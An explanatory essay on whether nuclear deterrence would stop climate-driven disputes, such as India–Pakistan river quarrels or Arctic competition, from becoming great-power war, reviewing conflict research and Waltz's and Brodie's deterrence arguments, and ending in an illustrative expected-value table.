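# Would nuclear deterrence prevent great-power war over climate change?

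## The question and the argument for deterrence in outline

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect nuclear retaliation that outweighs any gain. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the major powers had not fought a general war since 1945 mainly because of nuclear weapons and because only two states dominated world politics. Climate change alters river flows, harvests, coastlines and sea ice, and several of the states that may quarrel over these changes own nuclear weapons. Would fear of retaliation keep those quarrels from becoming a war between great powers?

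Suppose that two nuclear-armed neighbours depend on one river. It rises among glaciers in the upstream country and irrigates much of the farmland in the downstream one. As the glaciers shrink, the river floods one summer and nearly dries up the next. The upstream government builds dams to store water for its own dry years. When the river runs low, people downstream cannot tell from looking at it whether the cause is a weak monsoon or the dams, and the newspapers blame the dams. The two countries already dispute a stretch of border. After a second failed harvest, the downstream generals bring their prime minister a plan to seize the nearest dam.

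On one view, the downstream leader refuses to attack because no amount of water is worth losing her cities, and the upstream leader avoids provoking her for the same reason. On another view, she may approve a smaller attack, a raid on a single dam, because she believes nobody answers a raid with a nuclear weapon. The upstream army may then mistake the raid for the start of an invasion. Even if she refuses this year, the river may be worse in twenty years, when someone else holds her office.

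The case is invented but close to real events. India suspended its 1960 Indus waters treaty with Pakistan in 2025, according to the University of Manchester's *India-Pakistan water conflict highlights region's climate change vulnerability* (2025).

### Terms

A great power is a state with military and economic weight across several regions. Today the great powers are the United States, China, Russia and, in most accounts, India. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, a study for philanthropic donors, lists the same four. It predicts that the United States, China and probably India will be the largest economies of this century by a wide margin, and it includes Russia because of its arsenal and its record of using power beyond its borders. Nuclear weapons alone do not make a state a great power, so Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not qualify. Britain and France are borderline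 cases and matter here mainly as allies of the United States.

Climate-driven conflict is conflict that would have been less likely or less severe without climate change, whatever its other causes. The definition allows for other causes because states that fight over water usually have an older dispute as well. A raid on a dam counts if drought caused by climate change brought it forward or made it larger, but not if it would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe the same two countries in a world that did not warm, so every claim that a particular conflict was climate-driven rests on a comparison or a model.

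Waltz distinguished deterrence from defence. A state defends itself by making an attack hard to carry out, and it deters an attack by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards, even if it could do nothing to stop the attack itself. The downstream prime minister in the example may believe that her army could take the dam in a day, but the retaliation that would follow deters her.

A country's second-strike force is the part of its arsenal that would survive an enemy's first strike and could still retaliate. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, first published in 1958, Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, wrote that to deter an attack means "being able to strike back in spite of it". Counting the weapons on each side doesn't show whether either could do this, because one old bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many jets and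 missiles on the ground.

### The nuclear-armed states and the pairs in climate scenarios

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use. The United States and Russia hold around 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. Russia has perhaps 4,400, which leaves roughly 3,700 for the United States. China has about 620. SIPRI's figures for India and Pakistan are 190 and 170, as reproduced in Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026). All of these are outside estimates, and official data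 have become scarcer since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Only a few pairs of these states come up regularly in writing about climate and war.

- India and Pakistan, over rivers. In the US National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021), the American intelligence agencies put Pakistan's dependence on glacier-fed rivers that rise in India among the places at high risk of tension over water. Pakistan also needs frequent data from India on river discharge in order to warn its own villages of floods.
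- China and India, over rivers and a disputed mountain border. Fleishman and Shidore (2021), in *Melting Mountains, Mounting Tensions*, see climate change there as a possible catalyst for a conflict that could escalate "to the nuclear plane". China has announced a 60-gigawatt hydroelectric project on the Brahmaputra some 40 kilometres north of the border, according to the Woodwell Climate Research Center (2021), which worked with them.
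- Russia and the United States, with its NATO allies, over the Arctic. Melting ice is opening shipping routes and access to oil, gas and minerals.
- China and the United States, also in the Arctic, where both want a larger presence in a region that Russia dominates, as Axios' *Climate shuffles superpowers* (2021) describes. In the Indo-Pacific, rising seas threaten US bases in the region where the rivalry is sharpest.

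Solar geoengineering could set almost any two of these states against each other. It means trying to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. The American agencies worried that one country might try it alone, and that others would then blame that country for a flood or a failed monsoon.

An India-Pakistan war would involve only one great power, but it is relevant here because the two countries are nuclear-armed neighbours that have fought each other and share rivers under climate stress, and because Pakistan is an ally of China.

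In the UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026), officials judged that conflict and military escalation within and between states will become more likely as groups compete for farmland, food and water. The public text does not discuss nuclear weapons, but a fuller version that the government did not publish apparently does. ZNetwork's *For Their Eyes Only* relays a report in The Times that this version has sections on nuclear war in Asia over water and on a war between NATO and Russia over arable land. These accounts are second-hand, and the officials were describing a reasonable worst case, not a forecast. BusinessGreen's *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks* quotes one line from the same version, that reduced flow from Himalayan rivers would "almost certainly escalate tensions" between China,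 India and Pakistan. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means a probability of about 95 per cent or more, but the line applies this only to tensions and gives no probability for war.

### Three outcomes

The difference between tension and war is one of several that get blurred. The New Statesman (2026), summarising a television report on the unpublished version, reports that Himalayan water scarcity will raise the threat of conflict "and potentially nuclear exchanges". Several steps separate water scarcity from nuclear exchanges, and deterrence may work quite differently at each. Three outcomes need to be distinguished.

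A limited clash is fighting that both governments restrict in area, duration or weapons, such as the raid on the dam followed by some days of shelling and air strikes and then a ceasefire. A conventional great-power war is sustained fighting between the main forces of two great powers without nuclear use. In a nuclear war, at least one side detonates a nuclear weapon against the other, whether the target is a single armoured column or cities.

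These outcomes can occur separately. India and Pakistan could fight a nuclear war that was not a great-power war, and a conventional war between the United States and China might end without nuclear use. Evidence about one outcome also doesn't carry over to the others. When Waltz wrote of peace since 1945, he meant the absence of general war among the major states, and he acknowledged that they had taken part in smaller wars. His claim is compatible with Park's conclusion in *Nuclear Opportunism*, based on the conflicts of 2025, that states are exploiting the safety their nuclear weapons give them to fight conventionally for aims such as regional prestige.

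### Five premises

The case for relying on deterrence in a climate-driven dispute has five premises. Premises 1 to 3 come mostly from Waltz, who was writing about states in general, not about climate.

1. Each side can retaliate after any first strike. In the river case, both countries must have a second-strike force, and both must know it. The force need not be large. Waltz held that "not much is required to deter", in words quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, and that a low probability of getting a very destructive attack through is enough.

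2. Leaders would rather bear climate losses than risk that retaliation. Waltz put the general thought as a question: "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" His question is about gains. The climate version is about losses. The downstream prime minister is not reaching for something new; she is trying to keep the harvest her country used to have. So the premise has to be that even a severe and continuing loss looks better to her than a small chance of nuclear attack.

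3. The same fear prevents limited fighting or keeps it limited. Waltz reasoned that if large gains invite retaliation, states can hope only for small ones and so have "little incentive to fight". The premise has a strong form, in which the raid on the dam never happens, and a weaker form, in which it happens and both sides stop there.

4. War does not come by panic, misreading or accident. Fear of retaliation acts on decisions. It cannot by itself stop a false warning, a commander who exceeds orders, or a government that wrongly believes an attack is on its way and fires first. Christine Parthemore, a former adviser to the US defence department, raised this worry about India and Pakistan in Truthdig's *Climate Change and Nuclear Threats Are Twins*. She said that climate, economic and security pressures arriving together could make conflict between nuclear-armed states more likely even where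 it began in "miscalculation or misperception".

5. Climate stress leaves premises 1 to 4 true for as long as it lasts. That is a long time. The American agencies looked only as far as 2040, but noted that the effects of warming will intensify in the second half of the century and continue well beyond 2100. British officials saw a realistic possibility, by which they mean odds of 40 to just under 50 per cent, that Himalayan ecosystems will start to collapse from 2030, in a transition lasting anywhere from 50 to 1,000 years. A writer for the Indian outlet Defence Research and Studies suspects that the climate crisis is already wearing away the assumptions of rationality and stability on which deterrence rests.

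If premises 1 and 2 hold, no clear-thinking leader will choose a major war over water, land or sea routes. Premise 3 covers small fights that might escalate, and premise 4 covers wars that nobody chose. Someone can reject one of the five premises and still not expect a great-power war. For example, if fear keeps border clashes small but does not prevent them, people will still die there, but the great powers will avoid war. The premises can also be true to different degrees. A second-strike force may be almost certain to survive or only likely to, and leaders differ in how much risk they will take. "Deterrence would prevent war" is therefore shorthand for the claim that it would make war very unlikely, and the disagreement is largely over how unlikely.

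### The prior question

All this assumes that climate change pushes great powers toward war, and it may hardly do so. The American agencies had only low to moderate confidence in their judgements about how the physical effects would shape geopolitical conflict. They expected competition in the Arctic to be mainly economic, with the risk of miscalculation rising "modestly" by 2040. They thought the heaviest effects would fall on poorer countries, where the danger was instability and possibly internal conflict. Great powers are mostly better placed to adapt, but India is an important exception. It is among the 11 countries the agencies singled out as highly vulnerable, along with two other nuclear-armed states, Pakistan and North Korea.

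The chance of a great-power war over climate change is the chance that climate change brings two great powers to a point where at least one would fight if it had no nuclear retaliation to fear, multiplied by the chance that deterrence then fails. Either chance could be small. If the great powers reach 2060 without fighting over water, we could not tell from the peace alone whether fear of retaliation had held them back or they had never come close to wanting such a war.

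### Two literatures

Few people have studied nuclear deterrence and climate change together, and specialists on deterrence seldom discuss climate. On its programme page *Climate–Nuclear Weapons Nexus*, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says that officials and experts "have paid little attention" to the subject. Its own interest is chiefly in how climate change may affect nuclear weapons programmes. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) examined whether extreme weather could delay missile maintenance in the United States or stop stealth bombers from taking off at Whiteman Air Force Base. That work is relevant to premises 1 and 5, but it does not address whether a drought could bring a government to the point of war.

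Climate-security writers name the rivers and the rival states, often adding that those states have nuclear weapons, but seldom ask how the weapons would change the states' decisions. Michael Klare, who writes on resources and war, argued in The Nation that, other things being equal, rising temperatures will make nuclear war more likely. He cites social stress, the decay of states and armed violence in general. These are reasons to expect more conflict, but the case for deterrence depends on whether leaders in those conflicts would fear retaliation any less.

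Most of the evidence on how drought or melting ice affects relations between states comes from people who do not study nuclear strategy, and most of the evidence on how leaders behave under nuclear threat comes from crises unrelated to the climate. An answer has to combine the two, and few researchers have tested whether they are compatible. Some work does consider climate and nuclear risks together. The Center for Climate and Security (2017), a research group in Washington, convened a working group on climate, nuclear and security risks, and some of its experts feared that combined tensions over water and territory could raise the danger of nuclear detonations in South Asia. The study by Fleishman and Shidore was the first in a series on nuclear-armed states and climate.

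## Whether climate change pushes states toward war with each other

Climate change could bring two great powers close to war only if a change in rain, heat or ice caused a dispute between their governments and at least one of them thought the dispute worth a war. Researchers have closely studied whether such changes cause conflict within countries, but have done much less work on disputes between countries. They have almost no cases for studying whether one great power would go to war with another over such a dispute.

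Koubi (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict*, sorts the proposed causes into direct and indirect pathways. On a direct pathway, groups compete for scarce water or land. On an indirect pathway, climate change first cuts incomes or makes people move, and this leads to conflict. Koubi finds the indirect pathways better supported. However, they mostly end in protests, riots or civil war, so they are less likely than the direct ones to cause conflict between states.

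### From a change in climate to a quarrel between governments

Rivers are the clearest case. Climate Diplomacy's *Trends and Triggers* points out that when one country uses more of a shared river, the others necessarily get less. Koubi gives the Nile, the Indus and the Euphrates–Tigris as examples. Egypt takes 90 per cent of its fresh water from the Nile and fears that Ethiopia's new dam will reduce its supply in a drought. Ethiopia sees the dam as a symbol of sovereignty and development, according to *Rethinking Water as a Frontline Security Risk* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS also sees drought straining relations between the United States and Mexico. Most countries on these rivers are not great powers. The pair that matters most is China and India, followed by India and Pakistan.

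The main effects of a failed harvest are economic. Farmers lose income, food prices rise, and the government collects less tax just when it needs to spend more. Trouble between states starts when a food exporter bans exports to protect its own people. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, give such bans as an example of an adaptation that helps one country and can destabilise others. The United States, Russia and India all export a lot of grain and China imports a lot of food, so a ban by any of the three could sour relations with China. But an importer that one seller turns away can usually buy from another, so it would have little reason to go to war. It would take much larger harvest losses to cause the war between NATO and Russia over farmland that the unpublished British assessment reportedly considered. *Climate change as a driver of armed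 conflict* (2026), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, mentions one possible cause of such losses, a collapse of the Atlantic current system known as AMOC. It classes this as a low-probability, high-impact danger.

Fish cross the boundaries governments use to share them, and warming seas can change where they go. In *What have we learned about climate change and interstate conflict*, a review in a student journal, Lambert describes a dispute over mackerel quotas between Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and the European Union. They already had a legal framework for sharing the fish, but could not agree on the principles, how to calculate the quotas or the science. The dispute ended without war, in a bargain that favoured Norway.

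Fishing could set China and the United States against each other if China clashed with the Philippines, an American ally, in the South China Sea. Inverse, a popular science site, reports an estimate that the fishery there has declined by 70 to 95 per cent since the 1950s, and quotes a writer who describes China's fishing fleet as an irregular navy. Warming may not have caused the decline, though. Koubi cites research by Jiang and LaFree, who found that warmer water increased fish production in the South China Sea and was associated with less piracy there, whereas off East Africa it reduced fish production and was associated with more piracy. A clash over fish in the South China Sea would probably have causes other than warming.

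Melting ice in the Arctic gives states new routes and resources to compete for. Von Uexkull and Buhaug (2021), in *Security implications of climate change*, expect control of Arctic territory to become more strategically valuable and competition for resources to grow. Koubi, drawing on the political scientist Markowitz, writes that Russia and Norway have a particularly strong motive to compete because they already get part of their income from selling resources. Russia faces the United States across the Bering Strait, while China has no Arctic coast. Norway belongs to NATO, so a clash between Russia and Norway would involve the United States by treaty.

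Past data cannot settle how likely an Arctic war is, because the ocean was mostly closed in the years the data cover. The Joint Research Centre mentions a concern that competition there may raise the risk of conflict between states, but marks it "low confidence", its label for limited evidence, low agreement among researchers, or both. The American intelligence agencies expected the competition to be mostly economic. The interests that drive competition can also discourage war. Anyone who wants to ship gas through the Arctic needs insurance for the voyage, and fighting would quickly end that coverage.

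Migration is harder to connect to war between states. The proposed chain is that drought or flood drives people out, their arrival elsewhere strains jobs and public services, and resentment follows. According to Koubi, most of the resulting unrest occurs in cities, usually as protest. The Joint Research Centre finds limited evidence that climate-driven movement raises the risk of conflict, except in herding regions such as the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In a study of Bangladesh that von Uexkull and Buhaug summarise, Petrova found more unrest where migrants arrived, but no significant link between protests and migrants displaced by climate hazards. Such migrants mostly stay in their own country, and it is difficult to name two great powers that they would set against each other.

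Climate change could also draw great powers into a civil war on opposite sides. A drought lowers a farmer's earnings, so he gives up less by joining rebels, and it weakens the government by reducing its revenue. Once fighting begins, one great power may arm the government and another its opponents, and their own forces may end up close together. Russia and the United States backed opposite sides in Syria's civil war, which many people have linked to climate change. Before 2011, Syria had its worst drought on record, and farming families moved to the cities in large numbers. The Joint Research Centre nevertheless sees little evidence that drought and displacement were important in the uprising. It points to the protesters' political demands and the brutality of the government's response. Xie, Hao and colleagues, in *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, give climate a slightly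 larger role, citing recent evidence that low rainfall was one cause among others that presumably mattered more. If so, drought may have helped slightly to bring Russian and American forces into the same country, but the two governments' own choices mattered much more.

Measures against climate change could also cause friction. Von Uexkull and Buhaug warn that a rapid move away from oil and gas could destabilize states that depend on selling them, and Russia is the great power with the most to lose from this. The Joint Research Centre lists war over one country's solar geoengineering experiments among its poorly understood, low-probability risks.

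### What the studies of disputes between states found

Any of these chains can sound convincing when applied to one river or one sea. Researchers test whether they operate in general by comparing many pairs of states, called dyads, over many years, usually with one observation per pair per year. The outcome they measure is usually a militarized interstate dispute, a threat, display or use of force between states, whether or not war follows.

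Devlin and Hendrix (2014), in *Trends and Triggers Redux*, used rainfall to predict such disputes, separating long-run conditions from short-run shocks. The long-run conditions, or trends, were a pair of countries' average rainfall and how much it varied. The shocks, or triggers, were changes from one year to the next. Pairs with more variable rainfall had more disputes, as did drier pairs, though the link with dryness was weaker. But disputes were less likely in years when both countries had below-average rain.

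That last result goes against the old Malthusian expectation that shared scarcity makes people fight. Sawada, a political scientist at Princeton, argues that armies need food, money and transport, and a climate shock drains all of these. Scarcity can also push governments to cooperate on a fair division. An increasingly erratic climate would make disputes between the two neighbours in the river example more frequent over the decades. But they depend on the same glaciers and probably on much the same weather, so the worst years, when both are short of water, might be relatively quiet. Devlin and Hendrix measured rain, however, and a river fed by melting ice can run low in a year of normal rainfall. A dam can also make one country short while the other has plenty.

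Schmidt, Lee and Mitchell (2021), in *Climate bones of contention*, started a stage earlier, with diplomatic claims over territory, sea areas and rivers in Europe and the Western Hemisphere from 1901 to 2001. They tested whether unusual weather makes a state more likely to raise a claim, and whether it makes an existing claim more likely to turn military. They expected scarcity and uncertainty about a resource's future yield to matter. They report that large departures from normal weather, and volatile weather, raised both risks, particularly for states that wanted to change existing ownership.

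Slides from a conference version by Schmidt, Lee and Mitchell show more of the detail, though the final numbers may differ. The first question rested on 68,708 dyad-years and the second on 6,679 dyad-years in which a claim was already open. For each country and year they computed how unusual the weather was as

z = (this year's value − the country's long-run average) ÷ the country's standard deviation,

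so that a z of 1 for rainfall means a clearly wet year for that country and −1 a clearly dry one. They then estimated how z changed the odds of a claim or of a military dispute, holding constant the two states' relative power, alliances, distance and several other things.

Unusual weather had a weak effect on whether states made new claims. Unusual rainfall made new territorial claims somewhat more likely, but unusual temperatures went with fewer claims, especially at sea, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The effect on whether claims turned military was stronger, and rather strange. When the state making a territorial claim had a year one standard deviation wetter than normal, the odds that the claim turned military rose by roughly half, based on the study's coefficients. When the state defending the territory had a year that much drier than normal, the odds rose by about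 a quarter. The study found no effect distinguishable from chance for river and sea claims. Fewer than half of all claims in the data ever led to a military dispute.

In these data, the risk was highest when the challenger had plenty of rain and the defender was in drought, the opposite of the intuitive story, in which a thirsty country attacks a neighbour that has water. That fits Sawada's point about the means to fight, and another possibility he mentions, that a disaster weakens a country and makes it easy to exploit. It also fits Devlin and Hendrix's finding of less conflict during shared droughts. The two studies use different samples, so the agreement may be luck, but both make it doubtful that states use force out of desperation. The Schmidt study also leaves out Asia, including the Indus, the Brahmaputra and the Himalayan border.

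Gartzke (2012), in *Could climate change precipitate peace?*, studied the international system as a whole since European industrialisation and found that states had fewer conflicts with each other as the world warmed. Burning coal and oil warmed the planet but also made countries rich, and when he added measures of income, democracy, trade and international institutions, rising average income explained the trend best. The apparent calming effect of warming therefore came mostly from economic growth. Gartzke concluded that climate change need not be mainly a security problem, though it may matter on the edges of world politics. He also concluded that, because middle-income states are the most prone to conflict, climate policies that stall their growth could cause the wars people fear. India is a middle-income country today, and China was one when he wrote.

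His method can show only what happened on average while the world warmed a little. Warming averaged 1.3°C over the past five years, according to the Joint Research Centre, and governments may face two or three times that. Incomes also may not keep rising if the damage becomes large enough to slow growth.

Earlier results are just as mixed. Schmidt and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Stalley, which found that dense population and degraded soil were associated with more military disputes, but scarce fish and water were not. It seems that erratic rainfall makes military disputes somewhat more common, but that nobody has found a large or uniform effect.

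### Why findings about civil war do not carry over

Several hundred studies deal with climate and violence inside countries. Von Uexkull and Buhaug checked a decade of research against the gaps that 35 earlier reviews had identified, and found relatively little work on armed conflict between states, apart from studies of shared rivers. One reason is that wars between states are rare, while civil conflicts, riots and raids are frequent enough for researchers to map by district and month and compare with local rainfall.

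Mach and colleagues deliberately excluded wars between states. They thought earlier syntheses, which covered everything from suicide to world war, had combined kinds of violence whose causes were too different. They used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. Eleven leading scholars, chosen partly because they had disagreed in print, each gave an interview of six to eight hours and then met as a group for two days. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the last century, and their best estimates of its share of the risk ranged from 3 to 20 per cent. They ranked its influence well below that of low economic development, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence.

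They also estimated how likely climate was to raise the risk of conflict substantially. The average estimate was 5 per cent for conflicts to date, 13 per cent for a world about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, and 26 per cent for about 4°C, where individual estimates ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. The estimates for future warming assume that societies and incomes stay as they are today.

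Writers on international conflict have nonetheless used these estimates. Lambert's review of climate and conflict between states opens its case with the 5, 13 and 26 per cent figures. Xie and colleagues limit their review to violence within states because, they say, the literature suggests that climate-related war between states is "less likely". Mach and colleagues are among the sources they cite, but that group excluded war between states because its causes differ, and did not estimate its likelihood.

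Estimates for civil conflict can't simply be applied to war between states, because the mechanisms differ. Drought helps rebellions by making fighters cheaper to recruit and governments weaker. Neither effect helps a government attack another state, since it already pays its soldiers and its weakness is a reason to avoid war. A drought might still push a leader toward a foreign conflict, for example to distract angry voters, but that is a separate hypothesis and would need its own test.

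The most careful new study has the same limit. In May 2026 a team led by Tyler Bagwell, a statistician at Rice University, published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on armed conflict and two natural cycles of ocean temperature. One is the Pacific cycle of El Niño and La Niña, and the other is the Indian Ocean Dipole. Both shift rain around the world, and no government can influence them, so a year of El Niño is a kind of natural experiment. The team located the outbreak of 555 armed conflicts between 1950 and 2023, according to Table.Media's *Climate fluctuations* (2026). Students worked through news reports in several languages and could spend an hour on a single case, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*.

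Conflict was more likely in El Niño years than in La Niña years. The increase came from places that El Niño makes drier, with little sign of one in places it makes wetter. Risk did not rise in proportion to exposure, which suggests a threshold. Both phases of the Indian Ocean Dipole raised the risk in the Horn of Africa and Southeast Asia, according to the abstract reprinted in WashU's *Diana O'Brien Co-Authors a New Article*. Justin Mankin, a member of the research team, said in Inside Climate News's *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* that social, economic and demographic factors are far stronger causes of conflict than climate. The mechanism he proposed, easier recruitment for armed groups in unstable regions, applies to civil war rather than war between states. A strong El Niño has been forming since mid-2026, according to ISDO's *El Niño 2026* (2026), so more data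 will come soon, but they will be about the same kind of violence.

The Joint Research Centre's 2026 brief concludes with medium confidence that climate matters more for local, low-intensity violence, such as fighting between communities, than for major civil wars or wars between states. It also finds better evidence that climate changes how conflicts unfold than that it starts them. The brief is not independent of the Mach assessment, because von Uexkull and Buhaug wrote it and both co-authored that assessment. A small group of scholars has shaped much of the apparent consensus on this question. However, they have reported results that play down the dangers they study, which is some reason to trust them.

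### Fighting over water

Most researchers who study water conflict think "water wars", which governments and journalists have warned of for decades, is a misleading phrase. Koubi reports that countries sharing a river have often cooperated, and cites joint bodies such as the Nile Basin Initiative. Even Schmidt and colleagues, who expected scarcity to make river disputes more violent, noted that there have been few water wars. Tir and Stinnett, whose work Lambert summarises, found that treaties lower the risk of a water shortage escalating if they provide for monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement and give some authority to third parties.

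Yet counts of water violence are at a record high. Gleick (2025), in *Water Wars*, reports incidents in every region of the world. The count comes from the Water Conflict Chronology, a database run by the Pacific Institute, a research organisation in California. It lists more than 2,700 incidents over 4,500 years, and Mashhadi, in an interview with its co-leader Morgan Shimabuku, notes that the November 2025 update added more than 840 of them. Growth of almost half in one update partly reflects how hard people have searched, and recent fighting leaves more traces online than fighting in 1900 left in archives. Still, the rise since 2020 may well be real, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have damaged a great deal of water infrastructure.

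The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. The database sorts incidents into three types. Water is a trigger when people fight over it, a weapon when someone floods or cuts off an enemy, and a casualty when a war already under way damages the supply, such as by the bombing of a pumping station. *Water and war* (2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, acknowledges in its abstract that many of the trigger cases involve militias, villages or ethnic groups. The database would count the killing of a farmer at a well in the Sahel and an invasion over a dam as one incident each.

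Some recent water conflicts do involve powerful states. MacMurray (2025), in *Water Conflicts Surge Globally*, lists India's threat to restrict water to Pakistan, cyberattacks on water facilities in the United States and Britain, and the damage in Ukraine and Gaza. India made its threat in response to cross-border terrorism, not a dispute over water. Nuclear-armed neighbours are more likely to use water as a punishment in this way than to fight a war to obtain it. A government that controls a river can hurt a downstream rival without using military force, and a drier climate increases the harm it can do. If the downstream country treats a cutoff as an attack, the two are in a military crisis even though their original dispute was unrelated to water.

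### War, and great powers in particular

Statistical studies of climate and conflict between states look at disputes, which can be as minor as a warning shot across a trawler's bow. Few disputes become wars. Erratic rain could therefore make disputes more common without changing the number of wars, if the additional disputes are ones that both sides drop after a week. Showing an effect on war would require many wars with good weather records, and there have been too few wars between states since 1945. The only plausible case among great powers in that period is Korea, where Chinese and American troops fought each other from 1950, and nobody attributes that war to the weather.

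The limited research gives some reason to expect that climate change will do less to push great powers toward war than states in general. The Joint Research Centre lists what makes a society prone to climate-related violence: low development, dependence on farming, fragile or discriminatory government, and a history of political violence. Little of this applies to the United States, China or Russia. More of it applies to India, which has a very large farming population and which the American agencies counted among the highly vulnerable countries. The list is based on violence inside countries, so it is a better guide to riots in India than to the Indian army's plans for the Chinese border.

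Bad weather seems to matter most where a dispute already exists. Michelini (2025) makes this point about armed conflict in general in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*. The Schmidt results fit it, since weather mattered more for existing claims than for new ones. A drought would be unlikely to start a dispute between two great powers that had none. But China and India already have a disputed border, the type of claim on which Schmidt and colleagues found the clearest effect, and the United States and Russia already confront each other in the north.

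All of this evidence comes from weather variability in a climate that people had adapted to. Von Uexkull and Buhaug stress that the field has hardly studied long-term climate change, and the Joint Research Centre warns, with low confidence, that lessons from the past may lose their value as conditions move outside the range anyone has experienced. A government can wait out a dry year, but a leader who knows that a lost glacier will not come back may reason differently from any leader in the data.

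The historical record also cannot show whether deterrence has already hidden an effect of climate on war, because at least two great powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949. Schmidt and colleagues' sample starts in 1901, more than forty years before the bomb. Comparing the effect of weather on pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons would address this question directly, but in Europe and the Americas before 2001 only a handful of pairs had nuclear weapons on both sides, probably too few for this comparison.

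## How the threat of retaliation is supposed to prevent war

Because there are so few pairs of nuclear-armed states to compare, the case for deterrence has to begin with an argument about what leaders would choose. The economist Jacob Viner made such an argument within months of Hiroshima, in a memorandum for a conference in Chicago. In the memorandum, quoted in The New York Review of Books, he called the bomb "a war deterrent, a peace-making force" because retaliation in equal terms was unavoidable.

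Bernard Brodie, a historian of naval warfare at Yale, attended the same conference and worked the idea out at length. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that the bomb favoured whoever struck first only if the attacker had no need to fear retaliation. Many people at the time believed that it simply favoured the attacker. Ordinary explosives could also destroy a city, but the bomb could do it in a day and leave the victim no time to mobilise. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built it, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie answered that a state gains very little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own. Even if it evacuates its people in time, it still loses its factories and houses. No victory would be worth that loss, so Brodie concluded that the military, which had existed mainly to win wars, now had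 a different job: "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation, or even just the belief that there was one, was enough to deter an attack. He did not think the bomb made war impossible, and he expected it to encourage aggression by any state that could use it without being hit back. He allowed that the bomb might deter attacks on great powers "without preventing the political crises out of which wars generally develop" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012). So even under the original theory, which is about how states act once they are in a crisis, a drought could bring China and India to one.

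### Why nobody could win

In a war without nuclear weapons, a country whose armies are winning is usually fairly safe at home. Second-strike forces remove that safety, because the losing side can still destroy the winner's cities. The political scientist Jervis (1989) argued in *The meaning of the nuclear revolution* that this had changed the meaning of war and how statesmen think about it. Jervis argued elsewhere that neither superpower could win an all-out war because neither could protect itself.

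Waltz made the same point by contrasting Japan's leaders in 1941 with leaders who face a second-strike force. Japan attacked a stronger country hoping to seize resources, dig in and wait until the Americans tired and accepted a compromise. The odds were poor, but the attack was not irrational, because defeat looked distant and was likely to be limited. Leaders facing a second-strike force don't know whether their country will survive, and Waltz thought nobody finds that uncertainty encouraging.

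He added that nuclear weapons make land less useful for security, because a country that relies on retaliation doesn't need territory in which to absorb an invasion, as one that relies on conventional defence does. That removes one old motive for conquest, but not the motive in most climate scenarios, such as wanting a river for irrigation.

### How little a leader has to know

Before a conventional war, leaders have to estimate the strength of both armies, the loyalty of allies and how campaigns will unfold, which nobody can predict well. Waltz thought that many wars begin because leaders get these estimates wrong. Leaders considering an attack on a nuclear-armed state need to know only that some of its warheads may get through. "Do we expect to lose one city or two, two cities or ten?" Waltz asked. He held that leaders facing this question stop calculating risks and start looking for a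 way out, so even an estimate that is off by a factor of five leads to the same decision.

Waltz's example was China in the 1970s. An analyst writing as Justin Galen doubted that China could deter the Soviet Union with 120 to 160 missiles of questionable accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers, most of which the Soviets had probably located. Waltz thought Soviet leaders would instead ask what aim was worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, when they could not be sure of keeping Moscow.

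Waltz also did not think leaders had to be highly rational. They only had to dislike running catastrophic risks. He pointed to Idi Amin of Uganda, who stopped taunting Britain once it seemed that British troops might come, and to Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who kept a 1977 exchange of raids with Egypt from escalating. Hitler is a harder case for this argument. Waltz believed that the threat of nuclear retaliation would have stopped Hitler in 1939, but could easily imagine him in 1945 firing every weapon he had. He answered that no country would push a nuclear-armed enemy to total defeat, and that Hitler's officers might have disobeyed.

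Amin and Qaddafi faced conventional punishment, so their cases show at most that such rulers respond to harm. Any leader can see that a nuclear strike on their capital would be a disaster, but it is much harder to judge whether seizing a dam would make one more likely. The leaders in Waltz's argument need information to make that judgment.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real dispute. A government is thinking of seizing a disputed resource that is worth 100 to it. It has a 70 per cent chance of winning the resource by force, and a conventional war would cost it 20, win or lose. Its expected gain from attacking is

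0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50,

so without nuclear weapons it attacks. Now suppose there is a chance q that the war turns nuclear, at a cost of 10,000. The expected gain becomes

50 − 10,000q,

which is positive only if q is below 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. A risk of nuclear escalation above one in two hundred is enough to make the attack a bad idea.

Changing one number at a time gives these thresholds:

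| Case | Expected gain without nuclear risk | Cost of nuclear war | Attack stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Resource worth 200 | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| 90% chance of winning | 70 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
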